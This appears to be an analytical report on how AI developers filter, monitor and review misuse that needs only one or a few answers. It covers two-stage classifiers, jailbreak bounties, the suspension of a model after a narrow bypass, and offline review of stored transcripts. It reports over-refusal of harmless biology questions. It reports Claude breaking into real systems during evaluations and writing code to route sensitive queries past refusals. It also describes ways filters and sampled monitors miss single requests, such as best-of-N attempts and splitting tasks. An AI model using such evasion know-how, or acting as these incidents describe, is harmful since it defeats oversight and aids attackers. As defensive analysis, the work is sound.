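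Using two different detectors should help with single requests. If each had 95 per cent recall and their misses were independent, only one dangerous request in 400 would get past both. If they always missed the same requests, the second would add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agreed less often than two ordinary classifiers did, so their misses overlap less. However, the classifier only checks exchanges that the probe flags, so the engineers set the probe's threshold low. In December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the classifier.

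In that trial, the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. The prototype that withstood the first contest had refused about 44 per cent of ordinary queries, too many to be usable as a product. An improved version in the same 2025 paper blocked 95 per cent of new kinds of jailbreak attempts and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the new system and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", which took 30 hours to discover. Testers of the older design had found 13 in 695,000 queries. The improvement may be partly luck. At the old rate, testers would find about four in 198,000 queries on average, with a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

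A bigger problem for assessing low-volume misuse is that the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. A method that answered only one question perfectly, or only five, did not count. Anthropic had also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for narrower ones, so testers had less reason to look for the latter. It runs a permanent bounty programme on similar lines, with more than 100 active testers a month and up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The company said in February 2026 that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the programme's upgrade in May 2025. None of this measures how often a determined person with a single question would succeed.

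Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts and counted each exchange separately. The probe alone let through a harmful answer in about 1.4 per cent of them, and the probe and a classifier together did better. These results are closer to what a company needs to know about single requests, but the attacks were again old ones.

OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then assesses the conversations that are. Detecting a topic is easier than detecting harm, because a user has to hide the whole subject to get past a topic filter.

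The companies also differ in how readily their filters act. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's classifiers used to trigger on 42 per cent of a benchmark called FrontierBench and now trigger on 5 per cent, while the classifiers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never do. OpenAI's filters could be more accurate or more permissive. The trigger rate alone can't tell us which, because it doesn't show how many dangerous requests each filter would miss.

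### When the message does not reveal its purpose

Better training cannot remove every mistake, because a harmful request and a legitimate one can be identical. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same message and one of them intends harm. A filter that judges only the message has to either block all 1,000, including the 999 who mean no harm, or let the attacker through.

Biology has many requests of this kind. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of a snake's venom. A researcher and an attacker could ask some of the same questions about either topic.

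Anthropic sorts computer security requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use work includes developing exploits and breaking into networks, which security testers do every day with their clients' permission. Low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems, is more often defensive. Benign work includes tasks like debugging. Anthropic says that whether high-risk dual-use work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A single message rarely contains reliable evidence of either, since anyone can claim to have permission, although identity checks can supply some.

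Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block both prohibited and high-risk requests from everyone, whatever their purpose. An intruder and a security engineer who ask for the same working exploit should both be refused, even if they ask only once. This makes filtering easier, because the classifiers only have to recognise that the request is for an exploit.

Some tasks are still hard to classify. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find ordinary security flaws but not ones that other widely available models would miss. A request to check a program for flaws doesn't show which kind the model will find, so the filter may have to classify the request after the model has started work. Users can also split harmful work into parts that look harmless, as GTG-1002 did.

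### The safety margin

Filters make mistakes near any boundary, so Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. The classifiers block even probably harmless requests within this margin, so a dangerous request has to look clearly safe to get through.

The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks. A trick that makes requests look only a little safer than they are may unlock those within the margin without unlocking the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 was this minor.

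Outsiders have described the same events differently. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states that the restriction on using the model for cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". SecurityWeek reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the post did not show a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

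The two sides are partly using the word to mean different things. The hacker may have got answers the filter was supposed to block, and those answers may have been useless for an attack. The risk of low-volume misuse depends on whether any one of the answers would have given serious help, and an expert would have to read them to find out.

Anthropic considers narrow jailbreaks that reach harmful behaviour to be typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits the attacker. That reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who needs only the one answer the jailbreak unlocks.

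The safety margin also causes the classifier to block harmless requests from legitimate users. In a small June 2026 test published under the name seconds0, the classifier blocked 43 (36 per cent) of the 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions put to Fable 5. It blocked all of the high-school biology questions and 73 per cent of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was too small to give precise rates and came before the retraining in August, but the result fits Anthropic's account of the launch.

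Making a filter more robust can also make it block more harmless requests. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks in the 2025 experiment, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions it blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

The right margin depends on how much damage one missed request could do. Zvi thinks the narrower filters on Opus 5 are a great trade for anyone who can accept 99 per cent protection instead of 100. Suppose 200 people each ask one dangerous question. A filter with 99 per cent recall would miss about two of the questions, and one with 99.9 per cent recall would probably miss none. Two extra answers may be tolerable if each helps someone exploit a flaw that most users have already patched, but not if either could help someone complete a biological weapon.

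Even when Fable 5's classifiers block a biology request, the user may still get an answer, because the request goes to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't give a malicious user as much help, but Opus 5 also drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application. If someone needs only one answer, the fallback is a safeguard only if Opus 5 can't produce the answer, refuses to give it, or has its own filter that catches the request.

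## Do developers' safety standards cover misuse that needs only one or a few answers?

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block a dangerous request even if it is the only one a user sends, but the company's written safety standard doesn't require strong evidence that they can. The standard focuses on people who need a model's help for weeks or months. Other developers' standards are less explicit about this. In June 2026, a single bypass, which Anthropic considered minor, led the US government to restrict the company's two newest models.

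### The ASL-3 deployment standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities. ASL-3 covers both theft of the model and misuse by customers. The deployment standard, which covers misuse, requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

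"Persistent attempts" could describe someone who spends weeks trying to get one answer, or someone who wants help with a project for months. Anthropic mostly plans for the second. It interprets the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. Stricter readings would require it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or to stop the likely ones every time. Anthropic rejected these readings because it thought the downsides would be out of proportion to the benefits.

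When Anthropic first made this commitment, universal jailbreaks for AI models were widely available and almost anyone could use them. The company saw them as by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse and wrote the standard to block that route.

Because Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of queries, it focuses on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers detailed and correct. The standard likewise requires testers to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to "consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Getting one such answer once would not show that the safeguards fail. Anthropic also considers how universal a new jailbreak is when deciding how and how quickly to respond.

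The same focus makes Anthropic's 2025 forecast less reassuring about misuse that needs only one answer. Anthropic expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If they were available on one day in ten, at random, an attacker who got stuck would wait ten days on average for help. Getting stuck 36 times would mean about 360 days of waiting, which could ruin the project, while someone with a single question would wait about ten days in total. By February 2026 Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak of these safeguards, a better record than it had forecast, but the forecast leaves out narrow jailbreaks.

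Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was lower against threats that need relatively little guidance, and wrote that it did not read the standard as requiring strong assurance against them. It also promised to watch for changes in its assumptions, including how long an attacker would need access. If it learns of a change that could materially affect its argument, the executive responsible for the policy has 30 days to investigate and act. Anthropic did not specify how short the necessary access would have to become to count as such a change.

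### The risk reports of 2026

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 kept the assumption and said that it "shapes which attacks we prioritize". Anthropic was less concerned about jailbreaks that work only briefly or weaken the model's answers, because an attacker would struggle to use them to get useful guidance throughout a long project.

Anthropic also proposed an industry-wide standard under which each developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That aim covers any amount of use, including a single query. But Anthropic expects the argument to rest on evidence that safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" with jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works once and then stops working is neither reliable nor sustainable, so a developer could produce this evidence without addressing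 misuse that needs only one answer. Anthropic judged that it met the proposed standard.

The February report described less protection against novel weapons, where the likely attackers include experts who may need fewer answers. It listed only continued monitoring of what the models could do, with classifiers as a possibility for later. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In explaining the decision, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes. A near-total block applies from a user's first question, so by then Anthropic's practice went well beyond what its written standard required for misuse that needs only a few answers.

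Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 still gives priority to sustained use. Zvi objects to its focus on universal jailbreaks and complains that Anthropic essentially concedes his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that the company leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models. He understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks in practice Anthropic needs to deal with these risks. The omission matters here because an attacker who starts from a published software flaw may need only one or two runs of a capable model.

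### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) define dangerous capabilities by their results and don't specify a number of queries. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help attackers with low or medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm includes small chances of very large disasters, so in principle this standard covers a single answer that occasionally makes an attack possible.

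The companies differ more clearly in what they accept as evidence that their safeguards work. OpenAI lists several kinds of argument, including that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, which is relevant however few queries an attacker needs. Another is that monitoring will catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, which suits fraud or ordinary hacking much better than misuse that takes a single answer. Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, so its coverage of brief misuse depends on which threats its staff decide to analyse. Neither company excludes short interactions the way Anthropic did, but they don't set a separate test for them either.

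### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, the AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

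On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The Department of Commerce issued the order as export controls, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. It later named the source as a report by Amazon researchers.

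Anthropic complied but objected. It wrote that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, and that if governments applied this standard to everyone, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

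By 30 June Anthropic had studied the report with Amazon and the government. Its fuller description was more serious because it said that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the model's classifiers are supposed to prevent. Anthropic therefore gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

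These comparisons are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report would have given an attacker nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the technique itself is harmless, because the same prompts might have led Fable 5 to a flaw in other software that no weaker model could find. Ruling that out would require testing the technique on flaws that only a model of Mythos's ability can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such ability, but it does not describe such a test.

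On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that weeks of negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that the company had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. Anthropic meanwhile trained the new classifier against the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

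Anthropic is the source for the contents of Amazon's report, the government's reasons for acting, and the testing body's opinion of the safeguards, and it had a strong commercial interest in presenting the bypass as minor. Of Anthropic's claims, the comparison with other models is the easiest for outsiders to check, but they would need Amazon's report.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, also criticized the process. According to CyberScoop, he called the lifting of the controls good news but thought the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

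### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Once Fable 5 was available again, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

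Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The last column of the table shows how the axes apply to a secret technique that took an expert months to develop and finds one previously unknown flaw.

| Axis | What raises the score | Secret technique that finds one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers go beyond existing tools and help even experts | Possibly the maximum |
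| Breadth | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | Zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Depends on the technique |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Zero |

Anthropic gives two reasons for taking a technique's breadth into account. A broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets or repeat an attack at scale. It is also more likely to help with every step when harm depends on completing several. The ASL-3 standard is based on the second reason, though here Anthropic limits it to harm that takes several steps.

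The first reason is less convincing for a flaw in widely used software, because an attacker can use one exploit against every vulnerable machine without querying the model again. A jailbreak's breadth is the number of tasks it works on, which may have little to do with how many computers the attacker can damage.

The scale treats a jailbreak as more serious, other things being equal, if it works in fewer tries. In its earlier outline of the axes, Anthropic proposed a high score for ease of weaponisation if a jailbreak works on the first or second try, and a low score if it takes many attempts and skilled prompting. But the scale has no axis for how few answers the attacker needs once the jailbreak works.

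Instead, the draft deals with this by letting assessors raise the final level above the minimum set by the total of the four scores, but never lower it below that minimum. They can raise it if the model has produced a specific answer severe enough to require a response by itself, even if the jailbreak technique is narrow or unreliable. Anthropic's example is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software. Assessors can also raise the level if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other known ones.

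Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. The flaw became public in December 2021. In each of Anthropic's three examples, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify Log4Shell, but what other tools can do differs. Anthropic sets two of the examples in December 2021 and assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the jailbreak is more severe. The third is set today, when the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. A gain of zero ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however broad or easy it is.

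The December 2021 cases also show why the special rule is needed. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, although the flaw affected an enormous amount of software. Assessors could still raise the level under the rule, since Anthropic's example is a new critical flaw in widely used software. But they have to know what the model produced, and an attacker, unlike a researcher who reports the jailbreak, has no reason to tell them.

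By the same logic, the Amazon bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain if Anthropic's comparisons are right. That score depends on comparing the jailbroken model with the tools available now. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report measured harm against the tools attackers had in 2023. All eight models that matched Fable 5's exploit came out after 2023, so the same bypass could count as uplift when compared with 2023 tools.

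Current tools are the better comparison for deciding what to fix first. If attackers can get an answer from many other models, blocking it in one does little to stop them and makes defenders' work harder. But this comparison can hide a gradual increase in danger, because each new model makes the next one's answers look less exceptional. Attackers could become much more capable without any one jailbreak getting a high score. The comparison is also a poor measure of past harm. If an attacker had used a jailbreak to find Log4Shell a month before everyone else, and the company discovered this a year later, the measured capability gain would be zero by then.

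Anthropic partly addresses the gradual increase in its risk reports by judging both the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The draft CJS scale has no equivalent of the second judgement.

### When should a narrow bypass count?

Anthropic's argument that a narrow technique limits the attacker is sound for the novice in its biological threat model. Suppose a technique unlocks one dangerous question in ten. Someone who needed answers to 30 varied questions would probably get about three, so the technique would be almost useless to them. But if ten people each had a single question, on average one of them would get everything they needed.

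The argument also assumes that jailbreaks take a lot of work to find. Anthropic recently compared an automated system for finding them with the people who took part in bounty programmes for its biological classifiers between April and September 2026. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

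This comparison is more relevant to low-volume misuse than most of Anthropic's tests, because it is made separately for each question. It suggests that an attacker with good automated tools may need far less time to get a single answer than the human hours in earlier contests imply. It doesn't show that an outsider could get a dangerous answer in two days, because the best human entry on a hard question may have been a poor answer, and Anthropic's system may have had advantages that an outsider would lack. A company can also use such a system to find weaknesses and fix them before attackers find them. Zvi notes that the AI Security Institute appears to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods, and he doubts that even the institute is close to the limit.

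A government could instead treat every narrow bypass as a reason to withdraw a model. Anthropic is probably right that few models would stay available under such a rule, since testers with enough time will find some requests that a filter wrongly allows. A developer could comply by blocking the whole subject, as Anthropic did with almost all of biology, but blocking all of cybersecurity would take the model away from the people who fix security flaws.

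It is less clear that the US government was applying this rule in June. It gave no detailed reasons in its letter, and it lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had a new classifier. This looks more like a requirement to suspend a model until the developer has fixed a confirmed bypass. Such a requirement would not halt all releases, but it could take a model offline repeatedly. If someone reported a bypass every 60 days and each one took 18 days to fix, the model would be unavailable 30 per cent of the time.

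A rule based on the worst answer a bypass can produce would avoid both problems. The developer could keep selling a model after a bypass that exposed only routine flaws. It would have to act at once if a bypass gave someone an unknown flaw in widely used software or the missing step in a weapons project, even if that bypass worked for no other question. The special rule in the CJS scale comes close to this for cybersecurity, although it leaves the decision to the assessors. Anthropic lists no similar exception among the factors that determine its response to biological jailbreaks, where one answer might do more damage.

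Such a rule would be hardest to apply in biology. The developer would have to know which single answers are dangerous enough for the rule to cover, and specialists in Anthropic's trials disagreed about which reports were alarming. Anthropic's biological bounty programme tests jailbreaks on eight questions. Whether a jailbreak works on all eight or on none, the result doesn't show whether it would unlock the one answer that a particular expert is missing.

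## Can a later review find a few messages in time to matter?

When a filter lets a dangerous answer through, the company may still find the conversation later if it has kept a copy. This kind of later review, called offline monitoring, can't take the answer back, so it helps only if the user still has work to do before causing harm and someone acts on what the reviewers find.

A later review can use a slower, stronger model and information that didn't exist when the user sent the message. Suppose a real-time filter blocks 95 of 100 dangerous requests and a later review finds three of the five it missed. The company has then detected 98 of the requests but stopped only 95 from being answered.

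Reviewers often learn the purpose of earlier messages from what the user does next. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, which apparently failed, the group's members were asking Claude why. Such a question makes the purpose of earlier requests much easier to see. A user who needs only one answer may never come back, so reviewers have to rely on information from elsewhere, such as a police inquiry or a warning from another AI company.

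The same report gives examples of what a ban can't undo. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni group, its members had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs local models on local computers, and Anthropic acknowledges that closing the account did not affect it. Both projects took extensive use of Claude, and a single answer is even easier to keep after a ban.

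Finding a jailbreak after someone has used it can still help stop the next attacker, because engineers can train the filter against it. In 2025, Anthropic described plans to use offline monitoring to identify jailbreaks that people were using in practice and measure how often they found new ones.

### Months for a weapon, hours for an intrusion

Later review could help most in biology, where projects are slow. Anthropic can't rule out that a novice might get a detailed plan in one session and then spend months carrying it out. A real-time filter can stop the plan only during that session, but a reviewer who found the conversation a week later could still have months to alert the police. Anthropic prioritises biological attacks partly because they may come without early warning signs, so a stored conversation might be one of the few warnings anyone gets. A reviewer would have much less time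 if an expert asked about the last obstacle in a nearly finished project.

Intrusions can be over before anyone reads the transcript. In one of the attacks that Anthropic links to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. A daily review would have had about a one-in-eight chance of running during those hours. But in the wider campaign, the attackers used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a review in the first few days could have cut that short.

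Companies can respond quickly once they know about a problem. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. By then, the key had given access to Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks, so nearly all the delay came before Anthropic knew.

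### From "not actionable enough" to 30 days of storage

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had put less emphasis on offline monitoring for chemical and biological weapons because it hadn't found the method actionable enough to prioritise. It did not elaborate. One likely difficulty is that a flag on an old virology question reveals little about the person's purpose and comes too late to block the answer.

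Four months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began to keep all messages to and from these models for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* includes organisations that had zero-retention agreements in this rule. Anthropic already kept conversations from consumer accounts. By default no employee can read the messages kept under the rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. After 30 days the system deletes the messages unless it has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

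Anthropic justifies the rule by pointing to misuse that becomes visible only across many requests, such as espionage campaigns and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one will work. Best-of-N jailbreaking matters for low-volume misuse because a person who wants only one answer may need hundreds of attempts to get it, and those attempts form a pattern. Someone whose first attempt succeeds leaves no such pattern, however long the company stores the message.

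The Risk Report of August 2026 made a similar case for retaining data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a review on a personal security blog. The report added that criminals use stolen accounts and keys to attack the customers who own them, and that Anthropic had caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests over time. So the company had come to value stored data, but mainly for finding misuse that involves many requests.

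Thirty days is also short compared with the length of a biological project. If the police identify a suspect 45 days after a conversation, Anthropic will have deleted the conversation unless an automated system flagged it in time. A conversation that got past the real-time filter may well get past a similar automated review.

Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains a compromise the company announced less than three months after the rule took effect. Customers will be able to keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems will search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, including work on biological or hacking capabilities. They will send any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them.

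Thirty-day retention remained the default in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page that includes models designated in November 2026. Some coverage, including CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, treated the change as a retreat. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Real-time classifiers still run on that traffic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement if it finds misuse.

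Sending flags to the customer should work well when an employee or a thief misuses the account. A bank's security staff, for example, know who the employee is and what the job involves, which Anthropic's reviewers usually don't. The arrangement would fail if the customer itself were misusing the model. The platform behind the chikungunya request had already used a zero-retention service to hide its content, so the arrangement's success depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

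OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing, which CX Today describes as a way to monitor for safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. This protects privacy better, but if the company keeps neither, nobody can reread a conversation after learning something new. Anthropic argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can span multiple sessions and accounts.

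### Searching 133 million exchanges

Anthropic had an unplanned test of later review with the contractor traffic that ran without biological filters until April 2026. This traffic came from the company's human-feedback platforms, where employees of outside vendors rate and test models. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Reviewers therefore had no list of suspicious conversations and had to go back to the raw transcripts.

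Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that were potentially dual-use and none that was clearly concerning.

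The search suggests that a later review can reduce an enormous amount of text to an amount people can read. It left 62 transcripts to check, about one for every two million exchanges, and reading them at ten minutes each would take about ten hours. A service used by many biologists would produce more flags, but a company could still run such a search now and then.

Whether the search missed anything depends on Sonnet 5's recall. The red-teaming traffic offers one way to estimate that recall, because it contains requests that testers deliberately made dangerous. If testers had produced 500 dangerous transcripts and the model flagged 378, its recall on that material would be about 76 per cent.

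The red-teaming transcripts are also where misuse would have been hardest to recognise, because a malicious red-teamer's dangerous requests would have looked like everyone else's. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff read 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, so a single malicious one among them had about an 8 per cent chance of being read.

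The search also came late. Some of the conversations were eleven months old when Anthropic discovered the gap, and a biological project could have finished in that time. Anthropic could search them only because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, a search in April would have covered about 9 per cent of the period.

Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other, similar problems it doesn't know about. Zvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found traffic the classifiers didn't cover, rather than used a jailbreak.

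A separate investigation had a similar problem. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations for cases in which Claude itself had broken into real computer systems, and found three incidents. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. In August staff came across these and found a fourth incident, from January. A more accurate detector would not have found it earlier, because it would not have been run on those transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

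Continuous review requires further compromises because companies can't afford to examine everything thoroughly. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude for misbehaviour by the model, but reviews only 0.2 per cent of some kinds of traffic, according to ai.rud.is. At that rate, a single harmful exchange has a one-in-500 chance of being reviewed. A second stage filters out false alarms before people see the results. Zvi notes that this stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the correct detections. Sampling and filtering do little harm when the same behaviour happens thousands of times, but they can easily miss behaviour that happens only once.

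### How the five biological cases came to light

Anthropic published five biological cases in September 2026 and banned the accounts in all of them. Its report gives a duration, a number of messages or a trigger for only some.

| Research | Length and amount of use | What drew attention | Further action or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Length not given; the platform served dozens of researchers | A blocked request in May 2026 | Relay networks taken down; authorities and other AI companies told; operator back within days |
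| Avian influenza | Several weeks, thousands of messages | Not stated | None stated |
| Orthopoxviruses | About an hour, through a reseller that sent tens of thousands of messages in days | Not stated | None stated |
| Venom toxins | Not stated | Not stated | Banned for evading regional limits |
| Redesigned toxins | Several projects, with quarterly progress reports | Not stated | Banned for breaking the regional rules |

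The chikungunya case is the only one with a stated trigger, and the real-time filter had already worked there. Anthropic's staff kept learning about the platform behind the request after the ban, but their investigation did not end the operation. They found papers suggesting that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. They also found that the developer had changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude had written much of the code for this because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

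The users in these cases had also got around Anthropic's regional limits through resellers, rented US servers and similar methods. This broke the company's rules whatever the research was about, so Anthropic could ban the accounts without deciding whether the science was dangerous. It would not have this reason to ban someone with an ordinary account in a supported country.

The orthopoxvirus application is the closest of the five to low-volume misuse. Anthropic doesn't say how long after that hour of use it was discovered, but a delay of some weeks might not have mattered much, because a grant application comes before the work it describes and funders usually take months to decide. Acting on the discovery is harder, since an AI company can inform governments but can't stop a state-associated laboratory in another country from doing the research.

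Anthropic has also searched by institution, reviewing 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This kind of search could find even a single conversation, because the institution narrows the search and no pattern of use is needed. It misses anyone who hides their affiliation.

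### When violence comes first, or nobody tells the police

In two attacks with conventional weapons, the attackers' use of ChatGPT became public only afterwards. In one, on 1 January 2025, a US soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded, injuring seven people. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said the model had given him already public information and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. If so, a later reviewer would have found little reason for alarm in the answers and would have needed some sign of what he intended.

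In June 2025, OpenAI detected and banned an account for furthering violent activities. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI disclosed the ban after the shooting. It had considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. A report in June would have given the police about eight months to look into it, but it is unknown whether they could have prevented the shooting.

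OpenAI now describes its criteria for referral as flexible. A lower threshold would catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it would also refer many harmless people to the police. Suppose 10,000 users a year write about violence in a way that alarms reviewers, and ten of them go on to attack someone. If the company referred them all, it would report 9,990 people who were never going to attack anyone. Reviewers who found a single technical question about biology would have even less evidence, since the question need not mention violence.

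### What the caught cases leave out

It's impossible to tell from published cases how common low-volume misuse is, because people who send more dangerous queries are more likely to be caught. Suppose 100 people send 100 dangerous queries each, and another 1,000 people send one each. A detector that catches 5 per cent of dangerous queries would flag about 99 of the repeat users and 50 of the single-query users. Repeat users would then make up two-thirds of the known cases, although 91 per cent of the people misusing the model sent only one query. If the company investigated only accounts with at least three flags, it would find about 88 repeat users and none of the single-query users.

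Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. Those cases are much more useful for learning what attackers can do than for estimating how many attackers there are.

Police investigations instead begin with an attack or a suspect, so they can uncover a single relevant question in an account whose owner has died. But they cover only people who attacked someone or attracted suspicion for other reasons. Biological attacks are so rare that these investigations would give almost no information about how often people ask AI for help with them.

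The search of the contractors' traffic comes closer to an unbiased sample, because the model screened everyone's messages, whether or not their accounts looked suspicious. If it caught every case of misuse, finding no clear misuse among about 50,000 people would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one person in 17,000 had misused the models. If it caught only half, the limit would be about one in 8,000. Both figures leave out the red-teaming transcripts that nobody read.

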